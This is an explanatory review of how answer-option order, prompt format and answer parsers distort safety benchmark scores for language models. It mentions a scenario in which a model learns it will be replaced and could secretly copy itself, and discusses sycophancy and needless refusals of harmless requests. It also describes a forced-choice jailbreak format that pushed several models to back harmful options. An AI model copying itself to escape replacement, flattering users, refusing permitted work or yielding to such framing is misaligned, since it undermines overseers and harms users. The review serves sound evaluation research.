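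Averaging accuracy over different option orders can't remove clues in the options themselves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options from a legal test without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45 percent of the time and the first 8 percent, so its accuracy was 65 percent when the correct answer came last and 12 percent when it came first. Averaging over the four placements cancelled that difference, but the models could still recognise some correct answers from their content alone.

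### From early models to current ones

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported the often-repeated finding that reordering answer options can create a gap of 13 to 75 percent between a model's best and worst scores. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. For each question, they used the answer key to look for the order that helped the model most and the one that hurt it most. On a logic task, GPT-4 scored 92.3 percent with the original order, 84.2 percent with the most harmful orders and 97.3 percent with the most helpful ones. InstructGPT's scores on the same task ranged from 24.6 to 98.7 percent.

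These gaps effectively measure how many questions a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. Two evaluators who each used one fixed order would usually see a much smaller difference between their scores, because answers that changed from right to wrong would be partly offset by answers that changed from wrong to right. The gaps are therefore poor estimates of how much a different order could have changed a published score.

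*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the experiment of putting every correct answer in the same position, using newer models and five languages. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for four of the paper's eight models. None had its extended reasoning mode switched on.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, "think step by step" | Chinese, "think step by step" |
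|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that position bias shrinks as models grow and nearly disappears in models with extended reasoning. The results generally fit this trend, but larger models aren't always less biased. When answering directly in English, the largest Qwen3 model had a difference of 12.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 was nearly unbiased in English but not in Chinese, so evaluators can't assume that a result in one language holds in others.

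A model's accuracy can stay about the same even when many of its answers change. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options of a law-school admission test didn't significantly change any model's accuracy. Leading models changed 0.5 to 6.2 percent of their answers and small models changed 25 to 30 percent, but about as many answers became right as became wrong.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same on 1,700 harder questions. Reversing the options for GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 answers but raised the score by only six questions. Of the changed answers, 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong option to another.

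Some of those answers might have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Song and colleagues checked this by also sending every question eight times in its original order. The clearest results come from twelve models built to choose from a list without writing anything. Their choices agreed at least 91.9 percent of the time when the order stayed the same. When the order varied across eight presentations, each model answered wrongly at least once on between 23 and 64 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly. Order clearly affected these models' answers beyond the variation between repeated runs.

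### How a favourite letter changes a safety score

Suppose a model usually chooses by content but on a share λ of items chooses by place alone. Its expected score is

score = (1 − λ) × s + λ × Σ wₖfₖ

Here s is the score the model would get if it always chose by content, wₖ is how often it picks place k when it chooses by place, and fₖ is the share of items with the safe answer in place k. If the safe answers are spread evenly over K places, the sum of wₖfₖ is 1/K whichever place the model prefers. The bias still pulls the score towards the result of guessing.

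The position a model favours does affect its score when the safe answers are unevenly placed. Suppose the safe answer is A in 70 percent of the items on a two-option test. Two models each choose by position on 20 percent of the items and choose by content equally well on the rest. If one always picks A on that 20 percent and the other always picks B, the first scores 8 percentage points higher. The sycophancy items described earlier have this kind of imbalance.

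Order matters more when a model is uncertain. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) examined 41 model versions on 12 benchmarks and found that how often answers flip varies with accuracy and uncertainty. It also cites tests by Tamba, who detected position bias in four hosted models only when their accuracy was between about 60 and 95 percent. Many safety questions ask about opinions or choices, where a model may have no strong reason to prefer one option. Order could therefore matter more in these tests than in a knowledge test that is easy for the model.

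### What is known about order in safety tests

Controlled studies of option order are hard to find for the best-known safety tests, including BBQ, versions of TruthfulQA with lettered options, SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) and WMDP (multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks). Any estimate of how option order affects scores on these tests has to come from their design or from results on similar tests.

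WMDP's questions have factual answers, like MMLU's, so the MMLU results are probably a reasonable guide to WMDP. The order of the answer options can't affect scores on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because the model never sees the list of options.

BBQ's paired questions partly protect its bias score from a model's preference for certain answer positions. For example, a model that always picks the first person named may pick the stereotyped person when asked who was forgetful, and then go against the stereotype by picking the same person when asked who was not. The two answers cancel in the bias score as long as the options stay in the same order. A habit of picking or avoiding the position of "unknown" would not cancel, and it would change the error rate by which Parrish and colleagues multiply the score.

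The evidence is better for tests of behaviour. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. It varied the country and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts, and ran each one five times, with the options in a new random order each time. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the test measured tendencies rather than knowledge.

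In the scenarios about arms control, the models could either cooperate with an agreement or refuse. Seven of the eight models picked the second option listed slightly more often than the first. The most uneven was Llama 4 Maverick, which picked the second 65.3 percent of the time. If each order came up equally often, Llama cooperated about 30.5 percentage points more often when "cooperate" was listed second than when it was listed first. That difference is about as large as the one between the most and least cooperative models in the study, which cooperated in 59 and 28 percent of cases.

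Jensen and colleagues don't regard the effect of position as a major concern, which is reasonable for their own averages because they randomised the order. But someone who ran the same scenarios once, with "cooperate" always listed first, would have reported a very different figure for Llama.

The scenarios about whether to pursue nuclear weapons also had two options, but at least 99 percent of every model's answers were against doing so. The most uneven split between choosing the option listed first and the one listed second was 50.2 to 49.8. The same models could therefore show a strong position bias or almost none, depending on how strongly the content favored one answer.

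### The same items with and without options

Gringras ran a separate experiment on format after one way of embedding models in a larger system turned out to remove the answer options from most intermediate prompts. The October 2026 version of the study compares 220 items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Five models answered each form of each item twice, once directly and once through a procedure that combined three answers to the full question, giving 4,400 records. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers, pooled over models and procedures.

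| Test | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Without answer options, the models looked safer on all three safety tests, but each of the five models scored 7 to 11 points lower on MMLU.

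The effect on sycophancy varied greatly between models. The scores below are the percentages of answers that did not simply side with the user.

| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

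The least sycophantic model is GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice format but Opus 4.6 in the open-ended format. DeepSeek and Mistral also swap ranks, so two of the ten model pairs reverse order and Kendall's tau between the formats is 0.6.

Both leads at the top are uncertain. If the two procedures are counted as one observation per item, GPT-5.2's 15-point lead is about 1.8 standard errors and Opus's 15-point lead is about 1.9. The 30-point swing between them is about 2.6 standard errors, which is stronger evidence that the formats favour different models. These calculations treat the scores as independent, so an item-by-item comparison could give somewhat different figures.

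The samples for the other tests are small too. With 30 TruthfulQA items, a difference of 5.7 points amounts to fewer than two questions per model. For the ten questions about AI, the 95 percent interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so the experiment can't show that format had no effect on them.

On BBQ, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 6.7 points with answer options to 2.5 without them. Nearly every open-ended answer passed, which left little room for the models' scores to differ. Most of the difference between formats came from questions whose passage gives the answer, so the models' freedom to say "unknown" when evidence was missing doesn't fully explain it.

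A larger problem is that Gringras scored the two formats differently. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open-ended ones using separate instructions for each test. If the judge accepted vague answers from models that would have picked the wrong option, the open-ended scores would be higher even if the models were no safer. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the answer format alone.

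Vagueness may have helped the open-ended answers pass. Gringras pressed models to commit to an answer for 20 combinations of model and BBQ item, selected because of their earlier results. The judge passed 12 of these answers, compared with all 20 of the ordinary open-ended ones. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and some models still didn't choose. However, an audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers, also carried out by a language model, found none that the judge had passed too leniently.

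The MMLU result has a similar weakness. Some questions made little sense without their options, and dropping three questions that referred to the options reduced the multiple-choice advantage from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the direct runs. The remaining advantage may arise because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, but the change in scoring could also have contributed.

### The earlier finding of "fake alignment"

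*Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng et al., 2023) had already found a difference between formats on safety questions. It gave 14 models paired open-ended and multiple-choice questions about topics such as fairness, privacy and legality. The reported percentages imply 75 questions. On average, 95 percent of the models' open-ended answers were safe, but the models passed only 51 percent of the multiple-choice questions.

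Wang and colleagues call this gap fake alignment. They think safety training taught the models what a safe open-ended answer usually looks like, but not how to recognise which content is safe. They don't mean that the models were deceiving anyone. As a control, they compared the two formats on 100 science questions and found a difference of only about 5 points.

The scoring probably exaggerated the gap. Wang and colleagues asked each multiple-choice safety question several times with the options in different orders, and a model passed only if it chose the safe option every time. A model that always picked A would score zero, even if it had no preference for harmful content. With two options and two orders, random guessing would pass only a quarter of the questions. Three models scored below 25 percent, so some of their failures may be due to position bias. Wang and colleagues describe the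 strict rule only for the safety questions, so they may have scored the science control less strictly.

Position bias is a less convincing explanation when the best and worst scores are considered together. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 96 percent of the multiple-choice questions under the same rule, so the questions were answerable. The format also changed the ranking. Baichuan2-13B answered all the open-ended questions safely and Vicuna-33B answered 85 percent of them safely, but on the multiple-choice version Baichuan scored 45 percent and Vicuna 57 percent. The multiple-choice gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it isn't clear that Vicuna was better at choosing safe options.

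A training experiment further supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained two models on the safe answers to the open-ended questions until both scored 100 percent in that format. One model's multiple-choice score rose only from 17 to 29 percent, and the other's fell from 11 to 7 percent.

### Seven formats from open question to forced choice

The models that Wang and colleagues tested could always choose a safe option. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions without one. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options, and used seven prompt formats.

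The first format is the open question alone. The second adds the options without asking for a choice, the third presents the prompt as a multiple-choice question, and the fourth asks for the most likely option. The fifth asks the model to choose an option and explain why. The sixth also requires a concrete procedure, and the seventh asks the model to explain the procedure and suggest a better method if possible.

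Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response gave harmful help or supported a harmful option. They also recorded a stricter measure, which required concrete steps or other information that would make the harm substantially easier to carry out. For the main measure, they used three versions of a judge prompt to label each response, and three of the researchers settled disagreements.

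For most models, the success rate rose as the format put more pressure on the model to choose, and it peaked at the fifth format. In Chinese, GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.0 percent on the open question to 31.0 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0 to 72.3 percent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 1.7 and 5.7 percent. The average on the stricter measure rose from 4.7 to 53.4 percent in Chinese and from 5.0 to 51.7 percent in English, so the models were doing more than naming an option.

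This difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek barely showed on the open question, where their scores differed by three responses out of 300. The gap grew to 41 points when they had to choose and explain. In Gringras's experiment on BBQ, the open format also pushed the models' scores together. A test on which nearly every model scores close to 0 or 100 percent is a poor guide to how they would rank under more demanding conditions.

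More demanding prompts didn't always produce more harm. When the prompt also required a procedure, Llama 3.1 8B's rate in Chinese fell from 78 to 6 percent. An explicit request for instructions may have made the harmful purpose easier to recognise. The seven formats differ in both how much explanation they require and how strongly they force a choice, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of either.

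Further tests on GPT-4o suggest that the options were the main cause. Removing the request for an explanation lowered its rate only from 31.0 to 30.0 percent, while removing the options lowered it to 8.7 percent. For four models, Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question but replaced the options with harmless ones. Rates on the stricter measure, which had ranged from 27 to 71 percent, fell to 2 percent or less, although the models still usually chose an option. Much of the measured harm therefore depended on content that the evaluators had supplied in the options.

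Chen and colleagues also shuffled the four answer options given to GPT-4o. Among the questions it answered in both orders, it chose the same content 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Content clearly mattered more than position, but a third of the choices still changed. Without repeats of the original order, we can't tell how many of those changes were noise.

The largest rank reversal came from adding one option, "I refuse to answer". The table shows the effect on the fifth format in English.

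| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

DeepSeek looks much safer than Llama when the answer options include a refusal, but much less safe when they don't. With 300 questions per model, both gaps are more than nine standard errors, too large for sampling error to explain.

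The results also depended on who wrote the questions. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the fifth format in Chinese rose from 5.7 percent on the human-written questions to 99.7 percent on a set written by GPT-5. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more effective attacks, but acknowledge that the generated questions may also have been more ambiguous. If some were only borderline harmful, answering them would be a less serious failure.

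Chen and colleagues also tested in a small pilot whether training could reduce the problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse 210 forced-choice questions and to answer 210 harmless ones in the same format. The attack success rate on 60 new questions fell from 65 percent to zero, and the model didn't refuse any harmless questions. The new questions had the same format as the training ones, so the pilot doesn't show whether the safer behaviour would carry over to other formats. In Wang and colleagues' training experiment, safe behaviour on open questions carried over only slightly, if at all, to multiple-choice ones.

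### Why the formats can disagree in either direction

In these experiments, listing answer options made models look less safe on most tests and more capable on MMLU. The content of the options explains much of the difference. In a knowledge question, the options include the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. In a sycophancy question, they include the answer that would please the user, which may make that answer more tempting. Gringras suggests this explanation but didn't test it. When a harmful question has only harmful options, the model can't refuse by choosing one of them unless a refusal option is added.

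Evaluators treat a high score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, as a sign of danger rather than safety, because a model that scores higher knows more that could be misused. If answer options raise WMDP scores as they do MMLU scores, a model would look more dangerous with options than without them. Whether an adjustment should make a model look safer or less safe therefore depends on what the test counts as safe, and no single correction could convert multiple-choice scores into open-ended ones.

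The two formats can still broadly agree across a large group of models. Gringras notes that SafetyBench reported a correlation between multiple-choice safety scores and safety in written responses. But a correlation driven by large differences between weak and strong models is little evidence that the formats will agree on how two models with similar scores compare.

Measured position bias also depends on how a model's answer is read. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the written answers of instruction-tuned models with the option labels to which they assigned the highest probability. According to Gringras's summary, the written answers were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Label probabilities may therefore overstate the position bias in a model's written answers.

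### When format stops being arbitrary

The order and labels of answer options are clearly arbitrary choices. A safety score should not depend on whether "cooperate" is listed first, so averaging over orders removes an effect that isn't part of the property being tested. Whether to list options at all is harder to classify, because choosing an answer and writing one may be different abilities.

A fixed list can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with an added "None of the above" option and invited the models to propose their own action. In arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The original version allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". The sample covered only a few scenarios, but it shows that randomising the order of options can't correct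 for a missing one.

Whether the choice of format is arbitrary can depend on how the score will be used. A model that moderates content may have to pick from a fixed list of decisions, so a forced-choice test resembles its job if the test includes any "refuse" or "refer to a human" option on the real list. An open-ended test suits a chat assistant better. Either format could be defensible for measuring whether a model knows a fact, but the open-ended version needs questions that make sense without their answer options.

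In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that neither kind of written answer is enough to predict what an agent will do. They give the example of a model that learns a safer version will replace it. In a questionnaire, the model reads a few sentences that describe the situation and mention that it could secretly copy itself, and then says whether it would. An agent might find the same facts scattered through emails, chat messages and files, and would have to notice both the replacement and the opportunity without the help that a list of options gives.

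Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that researchers do not yet know how well questionnaire answers predict the behaviour of agents. If the answers and the behaviour turn out to agree closely, evaluators could choose whichever format is most convenient. Until someone has shown such agreement for a particular test, reporting multiple-choice and open-ended results separately seems safer than averaging them into one score.

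## Scoring the same outputs with different answer parsers

When an evaluator re-scores stored outputs with a second answer parser, any change in the score must come from the parser. A parser always gives the same output the same label, so the evaluator doesn't need repeated runs to measure noise. Where the two parsers disagree, the evaluator can read the output and see which one was right.

Re-scoring can't correct mistakes from earlier in the pipeline. Gringras ran BBQ questions through three agent frameworks (software kits for building systems around a model), and no model ever chose the "unknown" option. The answer options were missing from the prompt, so a better parser would not have helped.

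### One answer, three scores

In the BBQ question about the two book club organisers, A is the older person, B is the younger one and C is "cannot be determined". Suppose a model writes, "Option A assumes that older people are forgetful, but the passage doesn't say who was." On the next line it writes "Answer: C", with asterisks around the letter for bold.

A parser that takes the first option letter it finds records A, the stereotyped answer, while one that takes the last letter records C, the correct answer. A third parser accepts only a final line that consists of "Answer:" and a plain letter, so it can't parse this answer, which contains asterisks.

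The first-letter rule works for a model that gives its choice and then explains it. The last-letter rule works for a model that reasons first, but it would return B if this reply ended by explaining why B was also wrong. The exact rule rarely counts a stray letter as an answer, but it misses answers whose formatting differs slightly from the required format.

Llama 4 Maverick tended to reason at length before answering. When Gringras took the last valid answer in each response instead of the first, Llama's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7 to 93.0 percent, while the other models' scores barely changed. In Gringras's run of 300 BBQ questions, all six models scored between 88.7 and 96.3 percent, so the first-answer rule would probably have ranked Llama clearly last.

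Whether a parser takes the first or last marked answer hardly matters when responses contain only one. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems, using prompts that asked for the answer in a typeset box. Taking the first box instead of the last changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In the failures, the model either gave no box or copied the placeholder word "ANSWER" from the prompt, and neither rule could recover an answer from those responses.

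### How often parsers fail, and for which models

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured parser errors for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and adapted the parsing patterns of a widely used evaluation library to that format. For comparison, a large language model that could see the correct answer labelled every response. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 97.5 percent of a sample of 3,212 annotations.

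A pattern can fail by finding no answer or by extracting text that doesn't match the reference answer. An output ending in "Final answer: C, cannot be determined" could fail in the second way if the program expects only the letter. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of failure changed measured accuracy by on the multiple-choice tasks, and how many places each model moved in the ranking of 36.

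| Model | Total change | No answer found | Answer not matched | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | up 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |

Nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's loss came from answers that the pattern found but failed to match. An evaluator who checked only the share of unreadable answers would have seen almost nothing wrong, although the model had dropped about 18 places.

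Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, but there were exceptions. On open-ended mathematics, the pattern found no answer in over 60 percent of Llama-3 70B's responses, which lowered the model's score by 29 points. The 8-billion-parameter version lost less than one point for the same reason.

Losses were more similar across models on tasks that asked for an answer from a passage, where all 13 of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models lost between 12 and 31 points. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points but fell only about two places in the ranking. On the multiple-choice tasks, the Gemma models rose in the ranking because they lost almost nothing while some other models lost more than 20 points.

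TruthfulQA is the only one of the 15 tasks that evaluators commonly treat as a safety test. Averaged over the models, the pattern scored 92.5 percent of TruthfulQA responses correctly. The other multiple-choice results suggest that the error rate differed between models.

### A comparison with human scoring

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares pattern matching with human judgment. An annotator marked whether each output from three other models gave the correct answer, using 100 questions per task. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct according to the pattern, then the percentage according to the annotator. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems.

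| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84 / 89 | 56 / 66 | 57 / 92 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 79 / 85 | 59 / 73 | 59 / 90 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80 / 80 | 59 / 59 | 82 / 93 |

On MMLU, Gemma beats Qwen by one question under pattern matching but loses by five under human scoring. With 100 questions, a five-point lead is less than one standard error, so this sample alone can't show which model is better. The report's main results, scored by three judge models, support the human ordering, with Qwen ahead by 84.0 to 80.4 percent.

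The distortions are larger on the other two tasks. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen and Gemma tie when scored with the pattern, but Qwen leads by 14 points, or about two standard errors, when scored by the annotator. On GSM8K, Gemma's lead over Llama shrinks from 25 points with the pattern to one point with the annotator.

The correlations reported between the two sets of labels imply that the pattern never credited an answer the annotator had rejected, but did miss some correct ones. On MMLU, it missed six of Qwen's correct answers and none of Gemma's. The developers attribute the misses to bold, italic or boxed answers, and say that Gemma followed the requested format more strictly. The pattern's scores therefore partly measured whether models followed formatting instructions.

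### Separating accuracy from readability

Parser errors can also distort experiments on prompt layout, because a new layout may change the form of the output as well as its content. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured both effects for four models on seven question-answering tasks. Each question appeared in five layouts, one of which demanded an answer in JSON, a strict data format. Mehta's two measures are

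accuracy range = highest accuracy across the layouts − lowest accuracy

parseability range = highest share of readable answers − lowest share

The table gives the average of each over the seven tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy range | Parseability range |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

In the JSON layout, for example, Phi-4 was instructed to return a single JSON object without any markdown, the notation chat models use for formatting, but 85.3 percent of its responses began with the markdown symbol for a code block. The parser could read only 2.8 percent of the responses, and accuracy was 0.7 percent. Phi-4 scored far higher in other layouts, so the 0.7 percent hardly measures its knowledge.

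Mehta also fitted a regression in which accuracy rose by about 0.82 points for each extra point of parseability, after allowing for differences between models, tasks and layouts. Much of this relationship is arithmetic. Mehta scored unreadable answers as wrong, so

accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among the readable answers

If readable answers are correct about 80 percent of the time, accuracy has to rise by about 0.8 points for each extra point of readability. The regression shows that readability varied greatly between layouts, but not how much the layouts also changed the answers. An evaluator who wants to know that should also report accuracy among the readable answers, though these may be an unusual subset.

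Some of the failures may not be caused by the parser. Mehta stopped every output after 24 tokens, roughly one sentence, but one of the five layouts asked the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Many of those outputs probably ended before the answer. This is a mistake in the set-up, so these ranges are likely to be wider than they would be across sensible set-ups.

### Keyword lists and refusals

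Lin, Brown and colleagues found their list of refusal phrases mostly accurate, but the one that Zhou and colleagues tried missed most unsafe responses.

Gringras's study shows how a keyword classifier can produce false findings. An early version of the study used a keyword classifier to score responses to XSTest and OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that models often refuse. Gringras later scored the responses with a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash. Across 11,622 responses, the two methods had a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first much more closely in a validation sample, with a kappa of 0.86, so the keyword classifier was the outlier.

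Many of the findings concern a system called map-reduce, which splits a request into sub-questions, has the model answer each one separately and then combines the answers. Gringras compared five exploratory findings under both scoring methods. Four have simple numerical results:

| Finding | Keyword classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in needless refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
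| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's apparent softening on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate answers that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Only the first finding held up. The drop in agreement disappeared, the effect for DeepSeek changed direction, and most of the apparent leaks were scoring errors. The fifth finding was that models fell into three distinct types of safety behaviour. When the judge scored the outputs, the types remained distinct for clear-cut requests, but the models clustered on borderline ones.

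Gringras traces the errors to the long reasoning that these systems produce, which a keyword classifier misreads as partial compliance. In an invented example, an intermediate answer might read, "This question concerns a dangerous poison, so a responsible reply would explain the risks and give an emergency number." The classifier would count this as compliance because it contains no standard refusal phrase, although a reader would not, since it gives no harmful detail. Such text is common in map-reduce and rare when a model answers directly, so most of the errors occurred in the map-reduce results and looked like an effect of the system.

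### A pattern that matched the word "I"

A faulty parsing pattern caused another false result in the tests of agent frameworks. Gringras asked models factual questions about AI with two options, A and B, and measured a 48-point accuracy gap between CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Because both frameworks received the same kind of question, the error made the choice of framework appear to strongly affect what a model can recall.

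When the program found no clearly marked answer, it fell back on a pattern that accepted any capital letter standing alone. Responses from the Agents SDK averaged 765 characters and often began with phrases like "I can determine that", so the program recorded the answer as "I" and marked it wrong. CrewAI's responses were typically a single letter, which the program read correctly. The gap shrank to 15 points once Gringras limited the pattern to the letters A to E. Gringras attributes the remaining gap to formatting as well. The corrected pattern could still read the article "A" at the start of a sentence as an answer.

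The study's main experiment checked each extracted letter against the valid options. Gringras wrote the framework scorer later, under more time pressure, and left the check out. The study's specification curve didn't reveal the error, because a specification curve varies only the choices the researcher has thought of. Gringras found it by reading the outputs next to their scores.

### Unreadable and truncated answers

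Even a good parser can't interpret some answers, so evaluators have to decide what to do with them. They usually count them as wrong, drop them, or ask the model again.

Suppose model X gives a readable answer to 90 percent of questions and gets 80 percent of those right, while model Y is always readable and gets 75 percent right. If the evaluator counts unreadable answers as wrong, X scores 72 percent and Y wins. If the evaluator leaves them out, X scores 80 percent and wins. If the evaluator repeats each question that got an unreadable answer once, and X's rates stay the same, X scores 79.2 percent and also wins.

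The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Gringras's multiple-choice safety tests. The parser failed on 3.2 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's direct answers and 1.5 percent of Mistral Large 2's. Mistral led by 71.6 to 71.3 percent when failures counted as unsafe, but DeepSeek led by 73.6 to 72.6 percent when they were dropped. Each model answered up to 2,117 questions, so neither lead is larger than one standard error, and the two models appear about equally safe on these tests under either policy.

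The failure rate limits how much the policy can change a model's score. If every unreadable answer were safe, DeepSeek's score would rise by 3.2 points, from 71.3 to 74.5 percent, and Mistral's would rise from 71.6 to 73.1 percent. These ranges overlap, so the readable answers alone can't determine which model ranks higher. The policy can't reverse the ranking when the gap between two scores is wider than the failure rates.

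The policy also affected comparisons between systems. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score fell by 14.7 points when failures were counted as unsafe and by 10.7 when they were dropped. Gringras tested Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, which lets the model reason and use simple tools before answering. Compared with direct answers, ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points when failures were counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 when they were dropped.

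Truncation probably explains part of Gemini's result. Gringras ran the model through three services, one of which, OpenRouter, limited its output to 1,024 tokens. The parser failed on 3.0 percent of the multiple-choice responses from OpenRouter and on 0.6 percent from each of the other two services, both Google's own. In the ReAct runs on BBQ through OpenRouter, 11.3 percent of the final outputs were at least 1,000 tokens long. A low limit penalizes models that write long responses, regardless of what they would have answered.

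Gringras treated cut-off responses differently depending on whether they contained any text. The main analysis excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the output limit, but it counted multiple-choice responses with some text and no readable answer as unsafe. In the separate experiment comparing multiple-choice and open-ended questions, the program scored five unreadable sycophancy answers as safe. These were too few to affect the results, but they show that the default score for unreadable answers can differ even within one study.

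Counting unparseable answers as wrong makes sense if the model's answers will go to a program that also needs a fixed format. Dropping them is reasonable when testing the model's underlying tendencies, provided they resemble the rest of the answers. They may not, because difficult questions tend to produce longer reasoning, which is more likely to be cut off before the final answer. Dropping them would then make the model look better than it is.

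Keyword lists implicitly count garbled or truncated responses as compliance. This makes the model look less safe on a test of harmful requests and better on a test of harmless requests, where compliance is the right answer.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

If rigid scoring rules misread unusual outputs, much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies found may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* makes the fullest case for this. It tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model that saw the question, the response and the correct answer.

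The most striking result comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-probability scoring, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is mathematically impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

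The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. The study measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically and −1 when they reverse the order. For the same four open models, the average correlation over all pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the average would be 0.92 if 40% of template pairs differed by one such swap and the rest agreed. The results were similar with a different judge model and with more than 100 templates.

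The gain was smaller on the other multiple-choice tests. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The study also reports higher correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 for these tests, but those include three commercial models scored only with the judge. Adding these models could raise the correlation without making the ranking of the four open models more stable.

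In the multiple-choice comparison, the judge read an answer that the model had written, whereas log-probability scoring involves no written answer. These results therefore can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of letting the model write. Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite pattern in small models, whose scores varied more across layouts with written answers than with probabilities.

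Two of the benchmarks come closer to true re-scoring because the conventional method and the judge both scored written answers. On NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories, the conventional method counted words shared with the reference answer. Replacing it with a judge raised the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, the conventional parser could recognise equal expressions written differently, and the judge made almost no difference (0.959 against 0.965). These results support the narrower claim that crude matching rules exaggerate prompt sensitivity, while careful ones largely avoid the problem.

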